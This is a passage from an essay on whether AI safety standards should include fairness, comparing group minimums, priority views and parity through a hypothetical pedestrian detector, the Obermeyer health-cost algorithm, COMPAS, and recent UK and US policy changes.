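The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument for caring about minimums in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). He held that what matters morally is for each person to have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some had more. In one example, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

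Frankfurt's example of ten people is a good argument against parity, but a weaker one against minimising total harm, because someone who only wanted the fewest deaths would also save eight. Two people would still not have enough. Unlike the ten people, a regulator can refuse a product until it is good enough for everybody. Whether refusing helps depends on what people would have in the meantime.

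Derek Parfit proposed a different principle in his 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?". On his *priority view*, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. Parfit compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would even if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, the badly off have a stronger claim because of how badly off they are, not because others are better off.

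The priority view has no threshold. A simple way to apply it to the detector is to square each person's risk and add up the results, so that an extra percentage point counts for more when a person's risk is already high. Version 1 then scores 61 (9,000 × 0.03² + 1,000 × 0.23²) and Version 2 scores 52, where lower is better. Version 4, which has the small gap, scores 104. The priority view can therefore favour Version 2 even though Version 2 misses 180 more people than Version 1. With a gentler weighting than squaring, Version 1 could still score better.

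A person the detector misses is harmed just as badly in group A as in group B. Giving priority to the worse off therefore supports Version 2 only if priority depends on the risks people face beforehand. If it depends on how people end up, every miss counts the same, and Version 1 is better. Philosophers disagree about whether priority should depend on risks or outcomes.

HSE inspectors have used something close to a priority rule. The withdrawn note valued preventing a death at about £1 million. Where risks were already close to negligible, an operator might have to spend only one or two times that amount to prevent a death. Near the limit of tolerability, the multiple was at least ten.

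John Rawls went further than Parfit and put the worst-off position first. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he replied to Harsanyi that people who didn't know their place in society would have no basis for treating every place as equally likely. They would also be choosing once, for their whole lives. If they could secure a decent minimum, they would have little reason to risk it for more, especially if losing would be intolerable. Rawls added that people must be able to keep the agreement afterwards, and that someone at the bottom could hardly be expected to accept a bad life because others had gained more from it.

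The point about probabilities doesn't apply well to the detector, because everyone knows that group B makes up 10% of the population, but the point about keeping the agreement still applies, because a member of B has to live with Version 1 every day. Rawls's rule is stricter than a minimum, however. It would require choosing Version 4 over Version 2, because detection in the worst-served group is 88% with Version 4 and 86% with Version 2, even though Version 2 misses 340 fewer people overall. A minimum of 85% would permit either version.

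Rawls also wrote in 1974 that the rule was for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. That largely answers Harsanyi's objection about crossing the street. A standard for one medical device seems closer to the doctor's decision, but a standard for every car on the road is harder to classify.

A compromise is to choose the option with the best average among those that meet a minimum. In experiments reported in 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked small groups of students to agree on a rule for distributing income before learning their own share. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. This suggests that Rawls was wrong to expect people in this position to settle on his principle, although the students were dividing modest payments rather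 than deciding about road deaths. With a floor of 85%, the students' rule selects Version 2 of the detector.

### Is any minimum arbitrary?

Nobody can derive a minimum of 85% for each group from a moral theory, and a system that detects 84.9% of a group is hardly more dangerous than one that detects 85.1%. An overall pass mark of 93% is arbitrary in the same way, and so is a speed limit. It matters more whether the people who choose the number have good reasons for its approximate size.

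HSE based its limits on politics and on experience of what society had already accepted. It traces its work on tolerable risk to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, in which he said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. Its test for accidents that kill 50 people or more is based on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

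Limits of that kind are easy to defend but may have little effect. HSE concedes that its limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, about 1/21 of the limit for workers. A minimum strict enough to change a product will be more controversial, because somebody will lose money or a useful service.

A fixed minimum also gives a developer no reason to improve a group's results from 86% to 95%. HSE addresses this by requiring further reductions in risk below its limit wherever the cost is reasonable. An AI standard could combine a minimum with a similar duty to make improvements at reasonable cost, although somebody would have to judge what is reasonable.

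### When a minimum blocks a system that would help everyone

System Y in the table would reduce wheelchair users' injuries from 90 to 60 per 100,000. A cap of 40 would keep it off the road and leave their injury rate at 90, so a rule meant to protect wheelchair users would leave them worse off than having no cap.

Refusal might still be worthwhile if it makes the developer fix the problem. Suppose a one-year ban leads to a version that meets the cap and that the developer would never have made otherwise. The ban causes 30 extra injuries per 100,000 wheelchair users during that year, and the better version then prevents 20 a year, so after 18 months it has made up for the ban. Across the whole population, the ban causes 4.7 extra injuries per 100,000 people, while the improvement prevents only 0.2 a year because wheelchair users are 1% of the total. Making up for the ban would then take more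 than 23 years. If the developer would have fixed the problem anyway, or can't fix it at all, the ban achieves nothing.

A no-risk-transfer rule never blocks a system that makes every group safer, but it would block System X, which prevents nearly half of all injuries. Supporters of minimums must say either that this result is right or that the rule allows exceptions. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's safety benefit. They add that early deployment can transfer risk over time, if today's road users face extra danger so that future ones will be safer.

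Regulators have often found options between full approval and refusal. NHTSA let some car owners install a switch to turn off their airbags while it worked on the new rule. American pharmacists may give patients medicine in an ordinary bottle if they ask for one. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and allows exceptions, such as for emergency services saving lives. A regulator could similarly approve System X everywhere except near schools, or approve System Y on the condition that its results for wheelchair users improve by a certain date.

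A developer can also meet a minimum by excluding the group. British regulations protected young people and women of reproductive capacity from lead poisoning by barring them from certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture. A company whose face recognition fails for some customers might likewise turn them away, so a minimum for an optional service may also need a rule about access. Refusing service would not exclude pedestrians, who encounter robotaxis whether or not they are customers.

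### Which groups should have a minimum?

Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being over 65 or using a wheelchair, define 59,048 groups if each trait can be present, absent or ignored. No laboratory can test them all. Only a perfect detector could meet a minimum for every conceivable group, because "the people whom the detector misses" is a group with a detection rate of zero. A standard therefore has to define its groups by something other than the detector's errors.

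One sensible way to choose the groups is to look for a known reason why the danger might differ between them. Airbags strike small bodies differently, and sulphur dioxide affects people with asthma more than others. This method keeps the list of groups short, but it can leave people out. The 2000 airbag rule didn't require tests with a dummy representing a frail older person. The adult test for child-resistant packaging excludes people who can't open ordinary packages, including many with severe arthritis.

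The causes of errors alone don't determine which groups to check, either. Koopman and Widen suggest groups as different as road workers, children, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. A camera might have trouble with any of them, but history is also a reason to check some of them with particular care. People consulted by the Law Commissions were especially worried about disadvantages based on disability, race or sex. Choosing the groups is therefore partly a political decision, as critics say, but so is deciding to count only the total.

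A standard can sometimes set a minimum without naming groups. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets requirements for a car that approaches a crossing at up to 60 km/h and needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably. From that distance, the system must not miss any pedestrian in more than one video frame in five, and must place each one within 50 centimetres of their true position. The limit applies to every pedestrian, so good results for adults can't offset bad results for children. But the developer can test only a sample of people, so the engineers also required data covering a range of ages, sizes, gaits and poses, which meant someone still had to decide which differences between pedestrians might matter.

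## The view that performance should be equal across groups

Version 2 of the detector finds at least 85% of each group, so it meets the minimum, but it misses 14% of group B and 6% of group A. Supporters of parity think a standard should limit that difference, however well the detector performs on each group.

### Why limit the gap itself?

Supporters of parity argue that when a society permits a risk that people can't avoid, it owes everyone equal protection from it. Pedestrians, for example, never agreed to rely on a car's detector. The philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil have made a similar claim about criminal trials, arguing that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. On this reasoning, a member of group B can object to Version 2 even if 86% is a decent detection rate, because they face more than twice the risk of a member of group A on the same street.

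The principle requires equal performance across groups but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A detector that missed 23% of people in every group would satisfy it, so a sensible standard would combine a limit on the gap between groups with some other requirement.

A gap is also useful evidence because it often has a cause the developer could fix, such as too few pictures of group B in the training data. *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) discusses an algorithm that recommended caesarean sections more often for Black women because it ignored factors correlated with successful vaginal births, such as marital status and type of insurance. Including those factors might have made the algorithm more accurate and less biased.

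Closing other gaps can reduce accuracy or privacy. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing between three tools that predict whether a defendant would be dangerous if released. The first is fairly accurate but is more likely to overstate the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors for every group. The third is as accurate as the first and as neutral as the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky would let the developer decide, as long as the law sets no clear priority and the developer weighs the options carefully. A strict parity rule would exclude the first tool, so the court would have to accept either more errors or less privacy.

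Supporters of parity also point out that a fixed minimum goes out of date. Suppose detection improves to 99% for group A and stays at 86% for group B. The detector still passes, but a member of B is now 14 times as likely as a member of A to go undetected, up from 2.3 times. Limiting the gap to 5 percentage points would require at least 94% for B, and that minimum would rise as results for A improved.

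Someone who agrees with Frankfurt could reply that if 86% was enough before, group B has lost nothing. But what counts as enough depends partly on what is possible, and the result for group A is good evidence of what engineers can do. That evidence is weaker when one group is physically harder to detect, as small children are. A limit on the gap in percentage points also allows a larger relative difference in risk as detectors improve. Detection rates of 99.9% for A and 94.9% for B would pass, although B's risk of a miss would be 51 times A's.

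### Equal errors or equal flags?

These arguments support equal error rates, but not the equal flagging rates that demographic parity requires.

In the earlier example, a disease affects 20% of men and 10% of women. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a perfect test flags 200 men and 100 women. This satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity, because the test makes no errors in either group, but it violates demographic parity, which requires equal rates of flagging. Flagging 100 of each would miss 100 sick men, flagging 200 of each would wrongly flag 100 healthy women, and flagging 150 of each would miss 50 sick men and wrongly flag 50 healthy women. Any equal rate between 10% and 20% gives 100 people the wrong result.

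Demographic parity is easier to defend when the records are wrong. Suppose the disease is as common in women as in men, but doctors have diagnosed only half of the women who have it. A test that reproduces the records perfectly then misses 100 sick women, yet an auditor who relies on the same records finds no errors. A rule requiring the test to flag men and women at equal rates would at least reveal that something was wrong. But the developer still wouldn't know which women to flag, and the rule would do harm if the difference in the records were real.

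The other common defence applies to systems that hand out protection, such as free smoke alarms or extra visits from a nurse. Past neglect can make a group's need look smaller than it is. If a city allocates smoke alarms using records of emergency calls, a district where people hesitate to call will get too few. When nobody has a trustworthy measure of need and there is no good reason to think groups differ in need, equal shares are a reasonable fallback.

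A common check on selection rates in American hiring is the "four-fifths rule", which treats it as a warning sign when a group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that this isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that such a crude test will often flag practices that don't deserve scrutiny and miss others that do.

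### The algorithm that predicted cost

A well-known American case involves both faulty records and a protective good. Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial software to choose who receives it. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used programs, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

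The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

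The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They generally do, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this difference, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

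A simulation measured the effect of the bias by removing it. It compared white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, until those at the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this rise as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the rise came from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can predict perfectly. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with a model that predicted cost and 26.7% Black with one that predicted active chronic conditions. The share still nearly doubled, and this result is a more realistic guide to what a developer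 could achieve.

The change made the model somewhat worse at predicting cost and better at predicting health. The patients ranked highest by the health model accounted for 12.1% of all costs and 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 16.5% and 10.5% for those ranked highest by the cost model. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

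### Would a parity test have caught the fault?

A test of error rates against the software's own target, cost, would probably have missed the bias against Black patients. By that measure, a false negative is a patient who had large medical bills but whom the software did not select. Someone with five illnesses who rarely manages to see a doctor has small bills, so leaving them out counts as a correct decision. A perfect predictor of cost would make no errors in either group, so it would pass equalised odds, predictive parity and any group minimum, but it would still select too few Black patients.

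The real software wasn't perfect, but it was well *calibrated* for cost, which means that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues don't report false positive and false negative rates against cost, so an audit of those might have found some gap. An auditor could easily have wrongly concluded from it that the software was too generous to Black patients, because they were sicker and so had higher costs on average, and a calibrated score tends to produce more false positives in the group where high costs are more common.

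Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically, because the software selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Equal rates would have cut the Black share of those selected to 11.9%. The software would have looked unfair toward white patients under the four-fifths rule, because their selection rate was 63% of the Black rate, below the rule's 80% threshold.

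The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with health. Any of the error-based tests could have revealed it if the auditor had measured errors against illness. For a safety standard, the choice of what counts as an error can therefore matter more than the choice between an overall limit, a group minimum and parity. Ragnedda and Ruiu similarly argue that auditors who accept the objective they are given without question may approve a policy that treats people unequally. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives there were and why the measure stands for the real goal.

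For some systems, it is easy to check whether the output was correct. An auditor can watch the video to see whether a pedestrian was on the crossing, for example. Checking is much harder when the system predicts need, dangerousness or merit, and most of the philosophical dispute about parity concerns such systems.

### Does any statistic measure fairness?

The dispute began with COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to be rearrested. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest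 for both races. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, and when rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally can't have equal error rates and also give scores that mean the same chance of rearrest for each group.

One response is that some of these measures have nothing to do with fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a coin at random. Each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go into one of two rooms, also at random, and an algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose label is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions from the information available, and the algorithm ignores the rooms. Yet the results can look like this:

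| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 12 people at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 people at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

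The algorithm makes twice as many errors in Room B, even though the base rates are equal, because the coins there are harder to predict. It violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Hedden considers eleven criteria and concludes that ten of them, all except calibration, are not necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is unfair.

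Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object in *People are not coins* that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas researchers can estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years only by observing what happens to other people. They think predicting from other people's outcomes conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet further conditions to be fair, possibly including equal error rates.

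Hedden's paper already contains a partial answer. He asks readers to take any calibrated algorithm that predicts how real people will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan, and to assign those people to the rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between rooms, even though nobody has suffered because of their room. But Hedden acknowledges that a room, unlike a race, has no history of mistreatment and doesn't influence how people live or what the records say about them. His example shows that error rates can differ without unfairness, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often this is true of real gaps.

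Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against requiring equal false positive rates. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of a class with the same rubric, and 80% of the Bs she gives in each section are correct. Section 1 has 20 students who deserve an A and 10 who deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 who deserve an A and 20 who deserve a B. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them mistaken, and 20 in Section 2, 4 of them mistaken. The false positive rate, meaning the share of deserving A students who wrongly get a B, is therefore 10% in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that his section put him at a disadvantage.

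Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. He argues that a gap isn't unfair to a group if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group. Closing the gap would mean grading one section more leniently than the other, which would be unfair.

Long adds a case in which COMPAS scores are used to select people at high risk of rearrest for a cash payment. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would be paid. He accepts, however, that false positive rates can matter indirectly. For example, detaining many harmless people from one community may do more damage than detaining the same number across many communities.

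Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends comparing error rates. In her view, calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness is usually about how we act, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies after finding a bat in the house, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have it, because an untreated infection is fatal. Airport security searches people on slight suspicion, but a criminal court convicts only when it is nearly certain. It would be wrong to apply the airport's standard of evidence to one race and the court's to another.

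Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. On ProPublica's figures, this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. She concedes that this difference doesn't prove the tool weighed mistakes differently, because a group with a higher base rate tends to have more false positives anyway. Even Hedden's coins fail her test, with ratios of 3 and 1.

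She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate. Arrest records may reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Even accurate records can perpetuate an old injustice, for instance if a tool penalises people for leaving school early when their schools were bad. Using parity figures this way is more defensible than using parity as an automatic pass mark, and it is compatible with most of what Hedden and Long say.

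*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even calibration as a requirement. It argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that they should be open to correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the debate misses the point because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In the care programme, doctors made the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone.

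### Do these objections apply to a detector?

Long's own test has a different result for the pedestrian detector. Suppose Version 2 misses more people in group B because its camera works poorly on dark skin. A member of B would then have a very good reason to prefer being in A, since the same person at the same crossing would be safer with lighter skin. Base rates cannot explain the gap, because the detection rate covers only cases in which a person is present.

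The objections do apply if members of B simply walk at night more often. The detector might then be equally accurate for both groups in the same light, and the gap would resemble Hedden's rooms, with more hard cases in one group than in the other. A regulator should therefore compare the groups in the same light, distance and weather before enforcing parity. If the gap disappears, the problem is that the detector performs poorly in the dark, and a minimum standard for night-time performance would address that more directly than parity would.

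### Treating groups differently

Treating groups the same doesn't always produce equal performance. A chatbot that recommended the same dose of a medicine to everyone would endanger children more than adults. A detector could trigger braking at a lower level of confidence when a shape looks like a child, though this would cause more false alarms. Long similarly allows different thresholds when a mistake does more harm to members of one group. Hellman suggests letting a risk tool use race to decide how much weight to give other facts. For instance, unstable housing may predict rearrest better for white defendants than for Black ones, but a tool that ignores race has to give it the same weight for both.

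*AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that language models often failed to recognise relevant differences between groups. For example, Anthropic's Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. The researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should, and only then. Two models with nearly perfect scores on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 out of 1 on these questions. Instructing a model not to be biased made its results worse.

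The ten models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better. The popular tests are still flawed, because a test that rewards identical answers would penalise the chatbot for asking whether a patient is a child. A parity requirement in a safety standard should therefore compare how often people in each group come to harm, and leave developers free to treat groups differently where that reduces harm.

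Hedden would often look for the remedy outside the algorithm. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. A government could keep the charge without adding exemptions and cut income tax for low earners instead. This is reasonable when the harm is financial, but less convincing when a detector misses some pedestrians, because a tax cut doesn't make them safer and the developer is usually in the best position to fix the detector.

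## The view that fairness does not belong in safety standards

Hedden's suggestion that governments could correct unfairness outside the algorithm appeals to people who would keep fairness out of safety standards. Most of them think fairness matters, but some consider it separate from safety. Others think the engineers who write standards have no authority to settle it, or that it would take time away from catastrophic dangers and can't be tested in general-purpose AI. Someone could accept one of these objections and reject the rest, and some of them apply to requiring parity between groups but not to setting a minimum for each group.

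### How much harm, and who bears it

Suppose two driving systems each injure 100 pedestrians a year in the same city. The first injures a cross-section of the population, while 60 of the second system's victims are children. According to the conceptual objection, the two systems are equally safe, but the second is less fair. A regulator may prefer the first system, but should admit that the reason is fairness. Keeping safety and fairness separate also helps buyers, who can learn from a safety rating how dangerous a product is without having to guess how much of the score reflects the distribution of injuries.

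Ordinary safety rules don't neatly separate fairness from safety. Aspirin is safe for most adults but can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children. The warning goes on the label with the other safety information, and nobody regards it as a matter of fairness between children and adults. A parent wants to know whether a product is safe for children, which can't be learned from an average over everyone.

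Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue more generally in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias belongs there for the same reason as work on weapons. In their view, a good definition should explain what the field's existing projects have in common and help to reduce harm, and narrower definitions do worse at both. A definition that covered only catastrophes caused by future systems would exclude much of the field's best-known work, which consists of experiments on present systems. It would also separate problems that have the same cause. For example, a language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because of what its training data contained.

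Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, so their argument doesn't establish what a standard should require. They also place many questions about justice, power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because those questions aren't mainly about reducing harm. Their definition therefore includes bias that hurts people but gives no reason to include harmless differences between groups.

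A difference in pedestrian detection can hurt people, because those the software misses more often are more likely to be run over. When researchers reported in 2023 that detectors were worse at spotting children and darker-skinned people, a monitor run by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) listed the harms as injury, death and damage to human rights. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* classes nine of 13 news articles about the research as reports of an "incident" and four as reports of a "hazard", meaning that harm could follow but hasn't yet. "Hazard" seems more accurate, since the researchers were testing software and no car hit anyone. AI generates these labels, and the OECD asks readers not to treat them as its official view.

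The conceptual objection is stronger against parity limits than against group minimums. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 9,000 people in group A and 86% of the 1,000 in group B. An update then raises the figure for A to 94% and leaves B's unchanged. The detector now misses 360 fewer people and nobody is worse off, but the gap has grown from 4 points to 8, so the detector no longer meets a 5-point parity limit. A parity limit therefore doesn't measure danger, because a product can fail it by becoming safer. A group minimum of 85% doesn't have this problem, because a detector fails it only when some group faces more danger than the regulator allows. Supporters of parity can reply that society owes everyone equal protection. That may be true, but under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition it is a claim about justice rather than safety.

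### How safety engineers decide what counts as harm

System safety engineering grew out of American missile and aerospace programmes. Its practitioners begin by asking what the people affected can't accept losing. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook for STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) lists deaths, injuries, pollution and leaks of sensitive information, and includes any other loss that stakeholders find unacceptable. The analyst then works backwards to the conditions that could lead to the loss, the decisions that could create those conditions, and the reasons someone might make those decisions.

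Applied to the hospital care programme in the previous section, the analysis might go like this:

- **Loss:** a seriously ill patient gets worse for lack of extra care.
- **Hazard:** the programme ranks a sicker patient below a healthier one.
- **Unsafe decision:** the hospital doesn't offer the sicker patient a place.
- **Possible cause:** the software predicts cost, and a patient who has trouble getting appointments costs little.

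An analyst could find the fault this way without choosing a definition of fairness. They would only need to ask how the programme might overlook a sick patient. The analysis also covers the doctors who made the final decisions. It gives a reason to predict health instead of cost, but no reason to equalise selection rates.

STPA still depends on stakeholders to list the losses, and they could include unequal treatment or leave it out. The method therefore shows that safety engineering can address harm to a particular group, but not that a given standard must. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not base their own case on safety engineering. They reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of it, because that would exclude research that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power.

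### Who has the authority to decide?

The institutional objection is that the people who write standards shouldn't decide what counts as fair. Many are engineers employed by the companies whose products the standard will cover, and nobody elected them. They know how to measure a braking distance, but engineering expertise doesn't help anyone choose between fairness criteria such as equalised odds and predictive parity, which generally conflict. On this view, legislatures should make such choices and courts should apply them through discrimination law.

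The British government has drawn a similar line for its own AI testers. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation" (quoted in LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle said in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" and that his department handled those issues elsewhere, for instance through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

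Kyle also insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although the institute's actual work may have been narrower than his speech suggested. In a letter published by the UK Parliament (2025), Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

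The institute has kept its new name. It does research and doesn't set binding standards, so the decision is only indirect evidence of what the government thinks a standard should contain. Kyle's phrase is also narrower than the press release. An institute can let others decide what counts as discrimination and still measure whether a chatbot gives more dangerous medical advice about children than about adults.

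The institutional objection is weaker than it seems, because counting every injury equally is also a value judgement. Under ISO and IEC's definition of safety, tolerable risk depends on society's values, so a committee that sets only an overall limit has made a contested choice without discussing it. For the American airbag rules, Congress set the aim and the regulator's engineers worked out the tests, which suggests a better division of work.

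A legislature could pass either kind of rule on to engineers in this way. Without such instructions, a committee can defend a minimum more easily than parity. Hardly anyone objects to keeping cars from hitting children, even if people disagree about the exact level and about which other groups to name. A committee that required parity would have to choose a definition of equality as well as a number.

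Relying on discrimination law would also leave gaps. These laws mostly cover relationships such as employment, housing, credit and the supply of services, and a pedestrian has no such relationship with the company whose car hits them. Britain's Equality Act 2010 doesn't protect under-18s from age discrimination in services. Parents could sue after a crash, but probably for negligence or a defective product, so the court would still have to decide whether the car was safe.

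In the United States, discrimination law is getting weaker. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, which means disadvantaging a group without intending to. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Employment statutes still prohibit disparate impact, and workers can sue. But a detector that performs badly on dark skin because of its training data is a typical case of unintended disadvantage, so anyone who wants to leave this problem to discrimination law needs to say which law would cover it.

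### Do rules against bias force AI to give false answers?

Some American officials argue that rules against bias make AI less truthful. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump said a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. He told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

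The order overstated what Colorado had done. The state's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by high-risk systems, but it set no selection rate or error rate. A company might still have adjusted its results to avoid a lawsuit, so the worry has some basis.

Some bias rules do require false results, as demographic parity did in the earlier example of a disease that is more common in men. Equalised odds can have a similar effect when a test is imperfect. Suppose a test detects 90 of every 100 sick men and 80 of every 100 sick women, and the developer can't improve the results for women. The only way to equalise the detection rates is to tell ten of the 90 correctly identified men that they are well.

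A group minimum of 85% never requires a developer to give men wrong results, because doing so does nothing to help women reach 85%. The developer might be able to lower the threshold for a positive result in women, which would detect more women who are ill but also give false alarms to more healthy women. Those false alarms do harm, and a standard should limit them, but they come from greater caution about a disease and don't require anyone to suppress a correct result.

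A system can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Making the hospital software predict health as well as cost reduced its bias without falsifying anything.

The federal government's own AI rules also include contested values. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of his examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Agencies had until March 2026 to add the requirements to their purchasing policies. Also in July 2025, the White House's AI plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The Commerce Department had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and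 chemical weapons.

Under these changes, somebody has to judge whether an answer is ideological, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about fairness. Supporters would say the changes take an agenda out of AI, but anyone who thinks unelected engineers shouldn't settle contested values should have the same doubts about procurement officers making this judgment.

### Bias and catastrophic risk

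Many people who study catastrophic risk have the more practical concern that a team that must check a model for bias, privacy problems and copyright violations has less time to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few institutions know how to test for the weapons risk, while courts and regulators have dealt with discrimination for decades.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, has become narrower for a related reason. *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which they now leave to other assessments, including one by the United Nations' Independent International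 Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has human rights, information and democracy as one of its seven domains. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the narrower review, also helped to introduce the panel's report, so the two look more like a division of labour than a disagreement about whether bias matters. The narrower review also kept a chapter on reliability, which is relevant to bias because a model that regularly fails one group of users is unreliable for them.

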